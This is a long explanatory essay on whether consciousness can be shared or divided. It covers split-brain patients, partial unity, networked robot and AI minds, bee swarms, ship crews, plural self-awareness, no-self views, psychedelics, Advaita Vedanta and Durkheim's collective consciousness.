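In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a complete callosotomy and a fourth, BT, whose surgeon had to stop with about a centimetre of the corpus callosum left. In one test, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other.

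| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT did about as well as someone with an intact corpus callosum on every other test too. TJ insisted she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, although she could use that hand to locate touches on it. There were few trials, and some results were less clear. For example, NR named three of five objects in his left hand, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

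The disagreement with Pinto's team continued at a 2026 meeting, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Michael Miller, who worked on the new study, reported that some of the patients had repeated Pinto's task while his team tracked their eye movements, and had shown no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan presented the earlier findings and defended the single-agent view, but more cautiously than the 2017 paper, saying only that the operation does not "necessarily" create two agents.

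BT's results are surprising because his remaining fibres were in a part of the corpus callosum that researchers associate mainly with vision. Brain scans in Santander, Bekir and colleagues' *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* showed that activity in the two halves of the brain remained widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, but not in those with none. The team tested BT about six years after surgery, by which time his brain may have rerouted signals through the remaining fibres. In Fernandez's (2025) university news report, *New findings in split-brain science*, Miller's team asks whether unified consciousness is all-or-nothing.

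The neuroscientist Christof Koch argued at the same 2026 meeting that BT still has one mind and that the results support integrated information theory's prediction of a sudden split. But the results would also fit a gradual change in which one centimetre of fibres is enough to pass these simple tests.

Coordinated activity between the two halves of the brain does not settle whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six with a complete callosotomy, and found that watching a film increased synchrony between the halves. This doesn't require a direct connection, since brain activity also synchronizes between strangers who watch the same film.

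### Two streams, one stream or partial unity

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter defends the view that each hemisphere of a split brain has its own stream of experience. In a post about her book, *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, she explains why neither seems to notice the other. People normally tell themselves apart from others by which body they feel from the inside and can move directly. The two thinkers in a split brain, which Schechter calls L and R, share one body, so they can't tell themselves apart this way. When the left hand does something L didn't intend, L says "I didn't mean to do that", never "She did it". People struggling with addiction also repeatedly act against their own intentions without concluding that someone else is using their body.

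Schechter still thinks the patient is only one person. To be a person, in this sense, you must be able to think of yourself as the object of someone else's thoughts. R can do this with other people but not with L, so it can't feel embarrassed in front of L, for example. On this account, the number of minds can differ from the number of persons.

Pinto thinks the patient has one stream of consciousness but cannot fully combine its contents. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film with the sound out of sync. A patient who saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right would experience both words but could not put them together as "hotdog". This fits recurrent processing theory, according to which people can have experiences they can't report. But if the patient can never compare the words or mention both, it is hard to say what makes both words part of one person's experience.

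Partial unity is an intermediate possibility. Suppose the same patient also feels uneasy, and the unease depends on deep brain structures that both hemispheres use. With partial unity, there would be a single feeling of unease, not one for each hemisphere. The patient would experience it together with seeing "hot" and together with seeing "dog", but would not experience seeing the two words together.

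Results from the psychologist Justine Sergent suggest something like this. Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, describes how Sergent showed patients two numbers at once, one to each hemisphere, in conditions designed to prevent cueing. The patients could only guess whether the numbers were the same or different. Yet they easily indicated which was higher, which implies that the numbers were different. In a third experiment they could often tell when two numbers were equal, as long as the instructions avoided the words "same" and "different". An hour later, they again failed when asked whether numbers were the same.

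Sergent's explanation was that the hemispheres share information about quantity but not about which number is which. She did not claim that they share experiences. The shared information might be unconscious, or each hemisphere might have its own experience of it. Hurley suggests asking patients to indicate the higher number and, at the same time, say whether the two numbers are the same. If they learned to make their answers agree, this might be a sign that their consciousness had become more unified.

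Many philosophers find partial unity impossible to conceive. When you try to imagine experiencing A with B and B with C, but not A with C, you end up imagining all three together. Being experienced together seems to be like being in the same room. If Ann is in the same room as Bob, and Bob is in the same room as Carol, then Ann and Carol are in the same room. Hurley notes that Thomas Nagel also thought partial unity conflicted with our ordinary idea of a unified consciousness.

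De Haan and colleagues list Schechter among the philosophers who have discussed partial unity, and her account of L and R suggests the reply that nobody has to experience the gap between A and C. L would experience "dog" with the unease, R would experience "hot" with the unease, and each would find its own experience complete. We fail to imagine partial unity because we try to do so from a single point of view, but the patient has two. Being experienced together might then be more like being within earshot, since Bob can be within earshot of both Ann and Carol when they are too far apart to hear each other.

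This reply makes partial unity conceivable, but it doesn't show that any patient has it. Two streams of consciousness, each with its own feeling of unease, would produce the same behavior. A similar question about the Hogan twins is whether they have one headache or two.

De Haan and colleagues propose a test that could help show whether a patient has one decision-maker or two. The patient would secretly choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while researchers tried to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres regularly chose differently, it would be hard to maintain that a single agent was choosing. But the two hemispheres might still share a feeling, so the test couldn't rule out partial unity.

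Octopuses may pose the same problem without surgery, because their arms can carry out some movements without detailed instructions from the central brain. If an octopus is conscious, it is unclear whether its arms contribute to its experience, have experiences of their own, or do neither.

### Two hundred robots and a computer

In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson start with many bodies instead of one. They base their "ancillary mind" on Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. In their example, a computer called Aleph orbits a planet and stays in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that computers can be conscious and that consciousness depends on how a system processes information.

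If the robots only sent sounds and pictures to Aleph, there would be one mind with 200 sets of eyes and ears. If each robot thought for itself and exchanged simple messages with Aleph, there would be 201 minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in the cases in between, where the connections are fast and reach directly into each robot's thinking but are not quite close enough to make the whole system clearly one mind.

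Suppose twenty robots look at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen judge that 50% are blue, and four judge that 70% are. Aleph might accept the majority's figure or take the average of 54%, then send the result back to the robots. The four might then shift their estimates partway towards it. When a robot has to pick a flower, its own processors might favor one with a strength of 3.4 while Aleph favors another with a strength of 2.6. The robot carries out the stronger plan, wherever it came from. It is hard to say whether the robot, Aleph or the whole system made the choice.

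Now suppose Aleph expects one robot to have changed its estimate to 60%, and checks. The check is introspection, like asking yourself whether you are still angry, if Aleph and the robot are one mind, and communication if they are two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that if there is no definite answer to how many minds there are, there may also be no definite answer to whether the check is introspection or communication.

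One thought experiment suggests that the number of minds could be indefinite. It starts with 201 separate minds and adds connections bit by bit until there is clearly only one. It would be surprising if a single tiny connection changed the number of minds. Critics could answer that water also cools gradually and then suddenly freezes. But freezing changes how water behaves, and there is no reason to expect every system of increasingly connected minds to change its behavior abruptly, let alone at exactly the point where the number of minds changes.

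A critic could still hold, as integrated information theory does, that the boundary is sharp even if behavior never changes suddenly. The system might then switch between one mind and 201 while the robots went on saying and doing nearly the same things. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this implausible, but their own view is also hard to accept, because it implies that there may be no fact about whether Aleph and a robot have one experience of the flowers or two. Partial unity does not have this implication, since it could be definite that A and B occur together and that A and C do not.

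Schwitzgebel and Nelson also challenge people who accept that minds can overlap but insist that minds are always countable. In their example, a box of shared circuits gives each of the 200 robots the same 999,999 experiences, and each robot has one more of its own, such as a faint shape at the edge of its vision. If someone flips a switch that removes those extra experiences, either 200 minds become one because of a barely noticeable change, or there are still 200 minds with nothing in their experience to distinguish them.

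It might not be so strange for these minds to become one. Two hundred hiking routes that differ only in their last few steps become a single route if the park closes those steps. If a subject is just a collection of experiences, minds could merge in the same way. But people usually care more about the number of minds than the number of routes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask how many people would die if someone destroyed an ancillary system, and it would be odd if the answer depended on whether the faint shapes were on or off.

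They suggest that split-brain patients, people with dissociative identity disorder and the Hogan twins might also be neither clearly one mind nor clearly two. The same idea could spare Schwitzgebel from having to say exactly which smaller or looser organisations are conscious if the United States is, because consciousness might fade from one to the next.

### Minds made of minds

An ancillary system might also contain 202 minds, if Aleph, each robot and the whole system were all conscious. The whole could then introspect through conversations among its members. If the robots reported different figures for the flowers, the whole might feel their disagreement as ambivalence.

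In *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, Roelofs defends a version of panpsychism on which basic physical things have very simple experiences, which make up human experience as particles make up a hand. Physics seems able to explain a hand completely in terms of its particles, but not why being a person feels like anything. Panpsychists therefore treat experience as a basic ingredient of nature, like mass or electric charge. On this view, every human mind is already a combination of simpler minds, so a mind made of human minds would not be a completely new kind of thing. A materialist who thinks physics can explain experience will not need this argument.

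The main objection is that several subjects don't seem to combine into a single subject. In William James's example from 1890, twelve people each get one word of a twelve-word sentence. Each can think hard about their word, but nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence. The twelve conscious people give us no obvious reason to expect a thirteenth subject, whereas the right particles in the right places fully explain why there is a hand. Critics say that panpsychists therefore have as much trouble explaining how simple minds form a complex one as materialists have explaining how mindless matter forms a mind.

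Introspection raises a related problem for panpsychists. A patch of red looks smooth, and nobody who sees it notices billions of tiny experiences. Panpsychists can't say that introspection is misleading, because their case against materialism relies on what it reveals about experience. Roelofs proposes that introspection reveals enough to justify rejecting materialism, but not everything that experience is made of. This seems reasonable, since you can know exactly how a soup tastes without being able to identify every ingredient.

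That answers the objection that we would notice the parts of our experience, but not James's. If the twelve people told each other their words, they could all learn the sentence. Twelve people would then be conscious of it, but there would still be no obvious reason to think a thirteenth mind existed.

### Where an AI subject would begin and end

Recent papers ask similar questions about AI. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, points out that a chatbot may call itself "I" but depend on several models, stored memories and other programs, and that engineers can copy it or restore an earlier version. If it says it is afraid of being shut down, we need to know which of these things might be afraid. Khadangi suggests looking for a continuing process that must bear the consequences of its earlier choices and cannot pass them on to another process. *Consciousness in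 Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a puzzle by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gradually inserts insulation into a computer's wires until there are two computers running the same program. If the original computer was conscious, one experience seems to have become two, and Bostrom argues that similar changes could produce a fraction of an experience.

When many agents are linked, the conscious subject could be each agent, the whole network or something in between. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, note that testing one drone may reveal little about what a swarm can do, though their subject is awareness, not experience. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, proposes that consciousness arises when many models communicate and come to share a model of the world, which would make the network a better candidate than any single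 member. Fitz offers this as a research programme and has not yet shown it to be true. Agents that only exchange short text messages resemble the robots that think for themselves, so if they were conscious, each would be a separate subject by Schwitzgebel and Nelson's reasoning. Agents that shared much of their processing would be more like the robots connected to the box, and it might be impossible to say how many subjects there were.

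## How the answer changes with the meaning of "consciousness"

The disputes about nations, twins and split brains are about experience, but people also call a group conscious because it notices things, knows something about itself, or has members who feel united. Each of these could be true of a group with no experience of its own. For example, a swarm of drones could be aware of a target without feeling anything.

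### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and they gather on a nearby branch while several hundred scouts look for a new home. According to American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006), a first-rate home is a cavity of more than 20 litres with a south-facing entrance hole that is smaller than 30 square centimetres and several metres above the ground.

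A scout that finds a suitable hole flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, then circles back to repeat the run. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its length indicates the distance. After her first visit, she may perform 100 or more circuits for an excellent site but only a dozen or so for a mediocre one. She keeps revisiting the site and dances about 15 fewer circuits after each trip. A scout that starts with 90 circuits will therefore perform 315 in total (90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15), while one that starts with 30 will perform only 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference overall. The bees a scout recruits may also dance for the site.

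Scouts also interrupt each other. For *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2011), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues took swarms to an island without natural nest holes and offered them two identical boxes. They painted each scout pink or yellow to show which box she had visited. A scout from one box would butt her head against a bee dancing for the other and vibrate briefly. One such "stop signal" seldom had an immediate effect, but several made the dancer more likely to stop. While two swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. After the swarms had chosen, the numbers were 185 and 210, because scouts were now stopping dances for both boxes.

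*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a model of the whole process, in which the colony's response to a site corresponds to an animal's response to a stimulus:

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵤ − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the proportion of bees committed to site i, and xᵤ is the proportion not committed to any site. Site i gains supporters when uncommitted bees discover it (γ) or follow its dancers (ρ). It loses them when bees give up (α) or receive stop signals from supporters of another site j (β). In similar models, Seeley and colleagues found that two equally good sites could leave a swarm permanently divided, but that enough stop signals between the two groups would lead the swarm to choose one site.

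A swarm starts preparing to fly once about 15 bees are at one site together, whether or not the dancers agree. American Scientist reports a test in which researchers put five good boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them. Swarms then took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box. In another test, nearly all swarms chose a 40-litre box over four 15-litre boxes, although scouts never found the large box first.

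This can happen without any bee comparing the boxes. Most bees never visit a site, and *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* notes that most scouts visit only one. When researchers removed every scout that went to a second box, swarms still decided about as quickly. A scout may be able to tell that enough other bees have come to her site, but not that it is better than one on the far side of the island. The comparison that guides the swarm's flight exists only in the numbers of bees committed to each site.

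*Swarm cognition in honey bees* (Passino, Seeley and Visscher, 2008) lists several features that swarms share with vertebrate brains, including parallel processing and memory spread over many units. But the swarm's comparison of nest sites controls only one decision, and nothing suggests that the swarm can use it for anything else, as full awareness would require. In this respect a swarm is like a person with blindsight, whose guesses depend on information that they can't use freely, and it has at most a very limited kind of awareness.

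### How a crew finds its position

A ship's crew can do more with the information it gathers. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins spent long periods on the navigation bridges of US Navy ships. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats the whole navigation team as a single cognitive system and argues that such groups have abilities that nobody could predict just from knowing what each member can do.

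*Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) summarizes how one team fixed its ship's position in San Diego harbour. Up to ten people repeated the procedure about every three minutes. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, took the compass bearings of three landmarks through a telescopic sight and reported them over an intercom. A recorder wrote the bearings in a log and read them aloud, and a plotter used them to draw three lines on a chart. The ship was inside the small triangle where the lines crossed. Someone else measured the depth of the water. No one on the team was aware of everything that was going on.

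Two lines are enough to give a position, so the third is a check. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle they form gets bigger. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, explain that an observer may treat a bearing as three digits to read off a scale, while the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction and can therefore notice mistakes that the observer misses. The teams they watched made a surprising number of errors but caught virtually all of them.

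Unlike the swarm, the crew can report its position, reason about it and use it to plan a new course. It is therefore aware of its position in the same sense that List's FBI is aware of facts in an investigation. This awareness depends on many people, but anyone who looks at the chart can know the position too, whereas no single bee can hold the swarm's comparison in its mind.

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that solving a problem together requires several agents but not an extra agent made up of them. Defenders of group cognition had pointed to the paths that people wear across university lawns. Each walker prefers a short route but also likes to follow a visible track, and the resulting network can come close to the shortest one that connects all the buildings. Nobody intended this or even knew there was a problem to solve. Ludwig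 thinks such examples give no reason to credit the group with mental states of its own, and notes that two authors who divide up the chapters of a book don't form a group mind by doing so.

Ludwig's argument is convincing for the lawn, because the walkers never act as a unit on the information in the paths. It is weaker against the modest claim that a ship's crew is aware of where it is, if this means only that the crew's organisation makes the position available for steering. But Ludwig, like Adams and Aizawa, thinks a mental state must also have meaning that isn't derived from something else.

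In open water, one person usually does all of this work alone with much the same charts and instruments. That navigator is plainly aware of the ship's position after reading the chart. As with Otto's notebook, whether the chart is part of that awareness depends on how easily available information must be to count as part of it. A position the navigator could look up in two seconds is less available than one already in mind, but more available than one that would take an hour to calculate.

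### What a group knows about itself

A group can also have information about itself. Suppose an airline's safety department reads an anonymous report about a company that keeps skipping inspections, and recommends that the regulator take action. Then someone notices that the flight numbers are the airline's own, and the airline changes its procedures instead of writing to the regulator. It was already aware of the facts in the report, but it has now done the equivalent of recognising that they are about itself.

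Navigation teams have something similar. On some ships an "evaluator" watches how the others work and looks for mistakes, but does none of the calculations. Seifert and Hutchins point out that this gives the system a check it would otherwise lack on how well its results fit the world. A bee swarm has no obvious equivalent. Its scouts respond to the number of bees at a site, but nothing known about them suggests that the swarm represents itself as a swarm.

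Self-awareness of this kind requires no experience. Szanto adds that a group mind has no separate owner with a body of its own, so a group could review its beliefs without any individual beyond its members doing the reviewing.

### The members' sense of "we"

Two people walking together may each feel that *we* are walking, without putting this into words. That feeling is different from an organisation's record of itself, because a firm may keep excellent records while its staff feel no unity.

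Hans Bernhard Schmid, who thinks grieving parents can share one sorrow, argues in *Plural self-awareness* (2014) that the sense of "us" is itself a plural form of self-awareness. He means "pre-reflective" self-awareness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* explains as an awareness that people have before they reflect on their experience. For example, someone with a sore foot is aware of the pain as soon as they feel it, but reflects on it only when a doctor asks them to describe it. Schmid holds that this implicit self-awareness helps to make an individual mind one mind, and that the plural form does the same for a common mind.

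Philosophers disagree about what this commits him to. *Response to Schmid's paper* takes him to mean that the walkers' awareness of themselves as a group is the subject of their walking together. *Co-Subjective Consciousness Constitutes Collectives* counts him among those who do not treat this awareness as the self-awareness of a real subject.

The main objection is that the "we" exists only in each member. In the online discussion of Zahavi's talk *We in me or me in we*, one contributor compares other members of a group with earlier stages of one's own life. A person can access their own past from the inside, for example by remembering how a walk felt, but can't access the person walking beside them in this way.

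For example, two colleagues might leave the office by the same door and head for the station. One thinks they are walking together, while the other is listening to music and happens to be going the same way. The first colleague has a sense of "we" even though there is no "we" to be aware of. If one person can have this feeling alone, then two people who both have it may each have their own, rather than sharing one.

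Schmid could reply that the first colleague is under an illusion, and that plural self-awareness occurs only when both people take part. But he would still need to show that the two people then share one state rather than having two matching ones. He also accepts that a person who sincerely says "I'm in pain" has a special authority that others lack, and that nothing equivalent exists for "we". We would expect this difference if each member were aware of their own feelings and only had beliefs about everyone else's.

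### The "I" as a construction

Many people assume that consciousness must be private because it belongs to an "I". Some philosophers reply that the mind constructs this separate "I", and that experience can occur without it.

David Hume looked for a self in his own experience and reported finding only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or hatred. Jean-Paul Sartre argued in his 1930s essay *The Transcendence of the Ego* that the ego appears only when people reflect. When he was running after a tram, he was conscious of the tram, and there was no "I" in the experience. If someone had asked what he was doing, he would have said "I'm trying to catch the tram", but the "I" would have appeared only because the question made him reflect.

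Sartre argued that a person's experiences are already connected by what they are about and by how each continues from the last, so they don't need the "I" that other philosophers had thought necessary to hold them together. Someone following a tune hears each note as coming after the others without having to think of themselves as the listener. For Sartre, the ego was an object that people build up from lasting states and habits, such as a hatred that goes on for years, and it was no more inside consciousness than another person's ego.

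One could object that the runner had a faint sense of self and forgot it. Sartre would partly agree. PhilPapers lists him among the philosophers who think that experience always includes a minimal, pre-reflective sense of self. He denied only that this sense was an ego with a character and a history. He also thought each consciousness was complete in itself and closed off from others, so his argument against the ego doesn't imply that different people's experiences are joined.

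Buddhist philosophers had argued against a lasting self long before. In one dialogue, the monk Nagasena asks King Milinda whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the frame. "Chariot" is just a convenient name for the parts when they are suitably arranged, and the chariot is neither any one of them nor something additional. Nagasena says the same of a person, who consists of a body, feelings, perceptions, dispositions and moments of consciousness. Another argument is that all of these keep changing and none is fully under anyone's control, so none is a permanent self.

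This still leaves different streams of experience, just as two rivers are different even though the water in each keeps changing. Later Buddhists disagreed about whether separate streams exist. Dharmakirti, in about the seventh century, wrote a proof that there are streams of mind other than one's own. Ratnakirti replied some four hundred years later that one could never establish a boundary between one's own mind and another, because that would require being aware of both sides. But this shows only that nobody can observe such a boundary from within, and there could still be one.

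### Losing the sense of a boundary

People who take psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin sometimes report that their sense of being a separate self weakened or vanished, which researchers call ego dissolution. In 2016 Matthew Nour and colleagues published the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, a questionnaire on which people rate eight statements from 0 to 100. In an online survey of 691 people, respondents gave psychedelic experiences higher scores than experiences with cocaine or alcohol.

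Some of the statements are about losing all sense of self, while others are about feeling at one with the universe or being less absorbed in one's own concerns. A person could stop worrying about their career without losing track of where their body ends, so two people with the same total score could have had quite different experiences.

Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues injected 20 volunteers with 75 micrograms of LSD and scanned their brains, and did the same with a placebo on another day. The functional MRI results were usable for 15 of them. Volunteers who reported more ego dissolution tended to show a larger drop in coordination between the parahippocampus and the retrosplenial cortex, two regions involved in memory. Enzo Tagliazucchi and colleagues, who analysed scans from the same project, found that ego dissolution was associated with stronger connections between parts of the brain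 that normally work more independently. With so few people, these correlations could change substantially in a larger study.

The results are good evidence that the feeling of being a separate self depends on the brain and can fade while experience continues. They don't show that the volunteers' experience spread beyond them. Each volunteer had the drug in their own blood and the measured changes in their own brain, and the researchers in the next room didn't see the volunteer's visions. People who feel at one with everyone can't normally say what anyone else is thinking. The Hogan twins are quite sure that they are two people, but they are a stronger case for shared experience because information apparently does pass between them.

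Psychiatric conditions also show how wrong such feelings can be. Farrell and McClelland discuss people with "thought insertion", who report that some thoughts in their minds belong to someone else. One patient attributed his to "this chap, Chris". Nobody concludes that Chris and the patient shared a thought. People with Cotard's delusion may believe that they are dead, and they are wrong however strongly they feel it.

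The feeling of unity, like the ache in a tooth, doesn't show which physical processes make up the experience. The everyday feeling of being separate doesn't prove that a boundary exists either.

### One consciousness behind many egos

Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy whose best-known teacher is the eighth-century philosopher Shankara, holds that consciousness is ultimately one. Its followers value unusual states of consciousness, but this claim is not about what people feel in them. One of the school's arguments starts from the difference between whatever is aware and the things it is aware of. You can observe your body, your moods and even your sense of being "I", so none of these can be the awareness that observes them. Everything that distinguishes you from your neighbour, such as your memories and your character, is also something you observe. If the awareness itself has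 no such features, nothing distinguishes yours from your neighbour's.

Advaitins compare consciousness to the space inside clay pots. Each pot seems to contain its own space, but breaking the pots shows that there was only ever one space. The pots stand for the ego and the mind, which belong to individuals.

The rival Samkhya school objected that people are born, act and die at different times, which suggests that there are many selves. A modern critic would ask why you don't feel your neighbour's toothache. Advaitins can answer that the toothache appears in your neighbour's mind, and that minds are separate at the everyday level. This answer keeps the view consistent with ordinary life, but it means no ordinary observation could support it.

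Another difficulty is that two things, such as steel balls from the same mould, can be alike in every feature and still be two. An Advaitin will reply that the balls are in different places, whereas awareness has no location. But anyone who thinks awareness is a process in a brain will say it is located there, so the argument works only for people who have already rejected materialism.

Some contemporary philosophers, including Philip Goff and Itay Shani, defend a related view called cosmopsychism, which is that the universe as a whole is conscious and human minds depend on it. Roelofs and other panpsychists have to explain how tiny minds combine into larger ones, whereas cosmopsychists have to explain how the largest mind could contain many limited ones. Suppose you are anxious because you don't know the result of a medical test already in your doctor's computer. If the universe is conscious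 of the result, it is hard to see how its experience could also include your anxiety about not knowing it. Bernardo Kastrup compares individual people to the separate personalities in dissociative identity disorder. The comparison shows how one mind might seem divided to itself, though psychiatrists don't fully understand that condition either.

Both views hold that the ego is individual but that consciousness fundamentally is not. If either is right, it is wrong to assume that each mind is self-contained. But neither view implies that companies or crowds have a consciousness of their own. The single awareness described in Advaita would be no more present in a well-run company than in a group of strangers.

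### Durkheim's collective consciousness

The phrase "collective consciousness" often comes from the sociologist Émile Durkheim. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he used *conscience collective* for the beliefs and sentiments that the average members of a society share, which is different from sharing a conscious experience. The French word *conscience* means both "consciousness" and "conscience", and the moral sense matters here. Durkheim thought an act is a crime because it offends strong shared sentiments, and that punishing it helps keep them strong.

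Durkheim held that a society's shared beliefs form a system with a life of its own. They exist before any particular member is born, outlast that member's death, and put pressure on people who would rather ignore them. The same is true of a language, and nobody thinks a language has experiences. Durkheim's claim could therefore be true even if each experience belonged to only one person.

### Which disputes are about words

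The table applies each sense of "consciousness" to four cases. For ego, it distinguishes the idea of being a lasting individual from the feeling of being one. A company's name, charter and history might express the idea.

| Sense | Bee swarm | Ship's crew | Company | Person with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of surroundings | Very limited | Yes | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not partly in the tool |
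| Self-awareness, as information | No sign of it | Yes, about its position and errors | Yes, if it can recognise itself in a report | Yes |
| Ego, as an idea | No sign of it | In a weak form | Yes | Yes, and it may include the tool |
| Ego, as a feeling | Only if the swarm has experience | In the members, perhaps as "we" | Only if the company has experience | Yes |
| Shared beliefs and sentiments | Not in Durkheim's sense | Yes | Often | Only as a member of a society |
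| Experience | Open | Open for the crew as a whole | Open | Yes, but its extent is in dispute |

To test whether a dispute is merely verbal, Chalmers suggests that the two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. If one person says the FBI is conscious because it keeps track of an investigation, and another says it isn't because it feels nothing, they may find that they agree about everything except how to use "conscious". A follower of Durkheim and someone who thinks that only individuals have feelings need not disagree either.

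The argument over Hutchins's crew is partly about how to use the word "cognition". Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admires Hutchins's account of the bridge but thinks it would be no less convincing without any talk of cognition. Hutchins and Button agree about who read which instrument and who drew which line. Ludwig disagrees with defenders of group minds about more than wording, because he denies that the crew has any mental states beyond those of its members.

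Other disagreements also remain when people avoid the word "consciousness". List and Schwitzgebel can give the same detailed description of an organisation and still disagree about whether there is anything it is like to be that organisation. Clark and Noë can agree on every movement of a hand but not on whether the hand is part of what the person feels. Schmid and his critics can accept that two walkers both feel "we" and still disagree about whether that feeling is one state or two.
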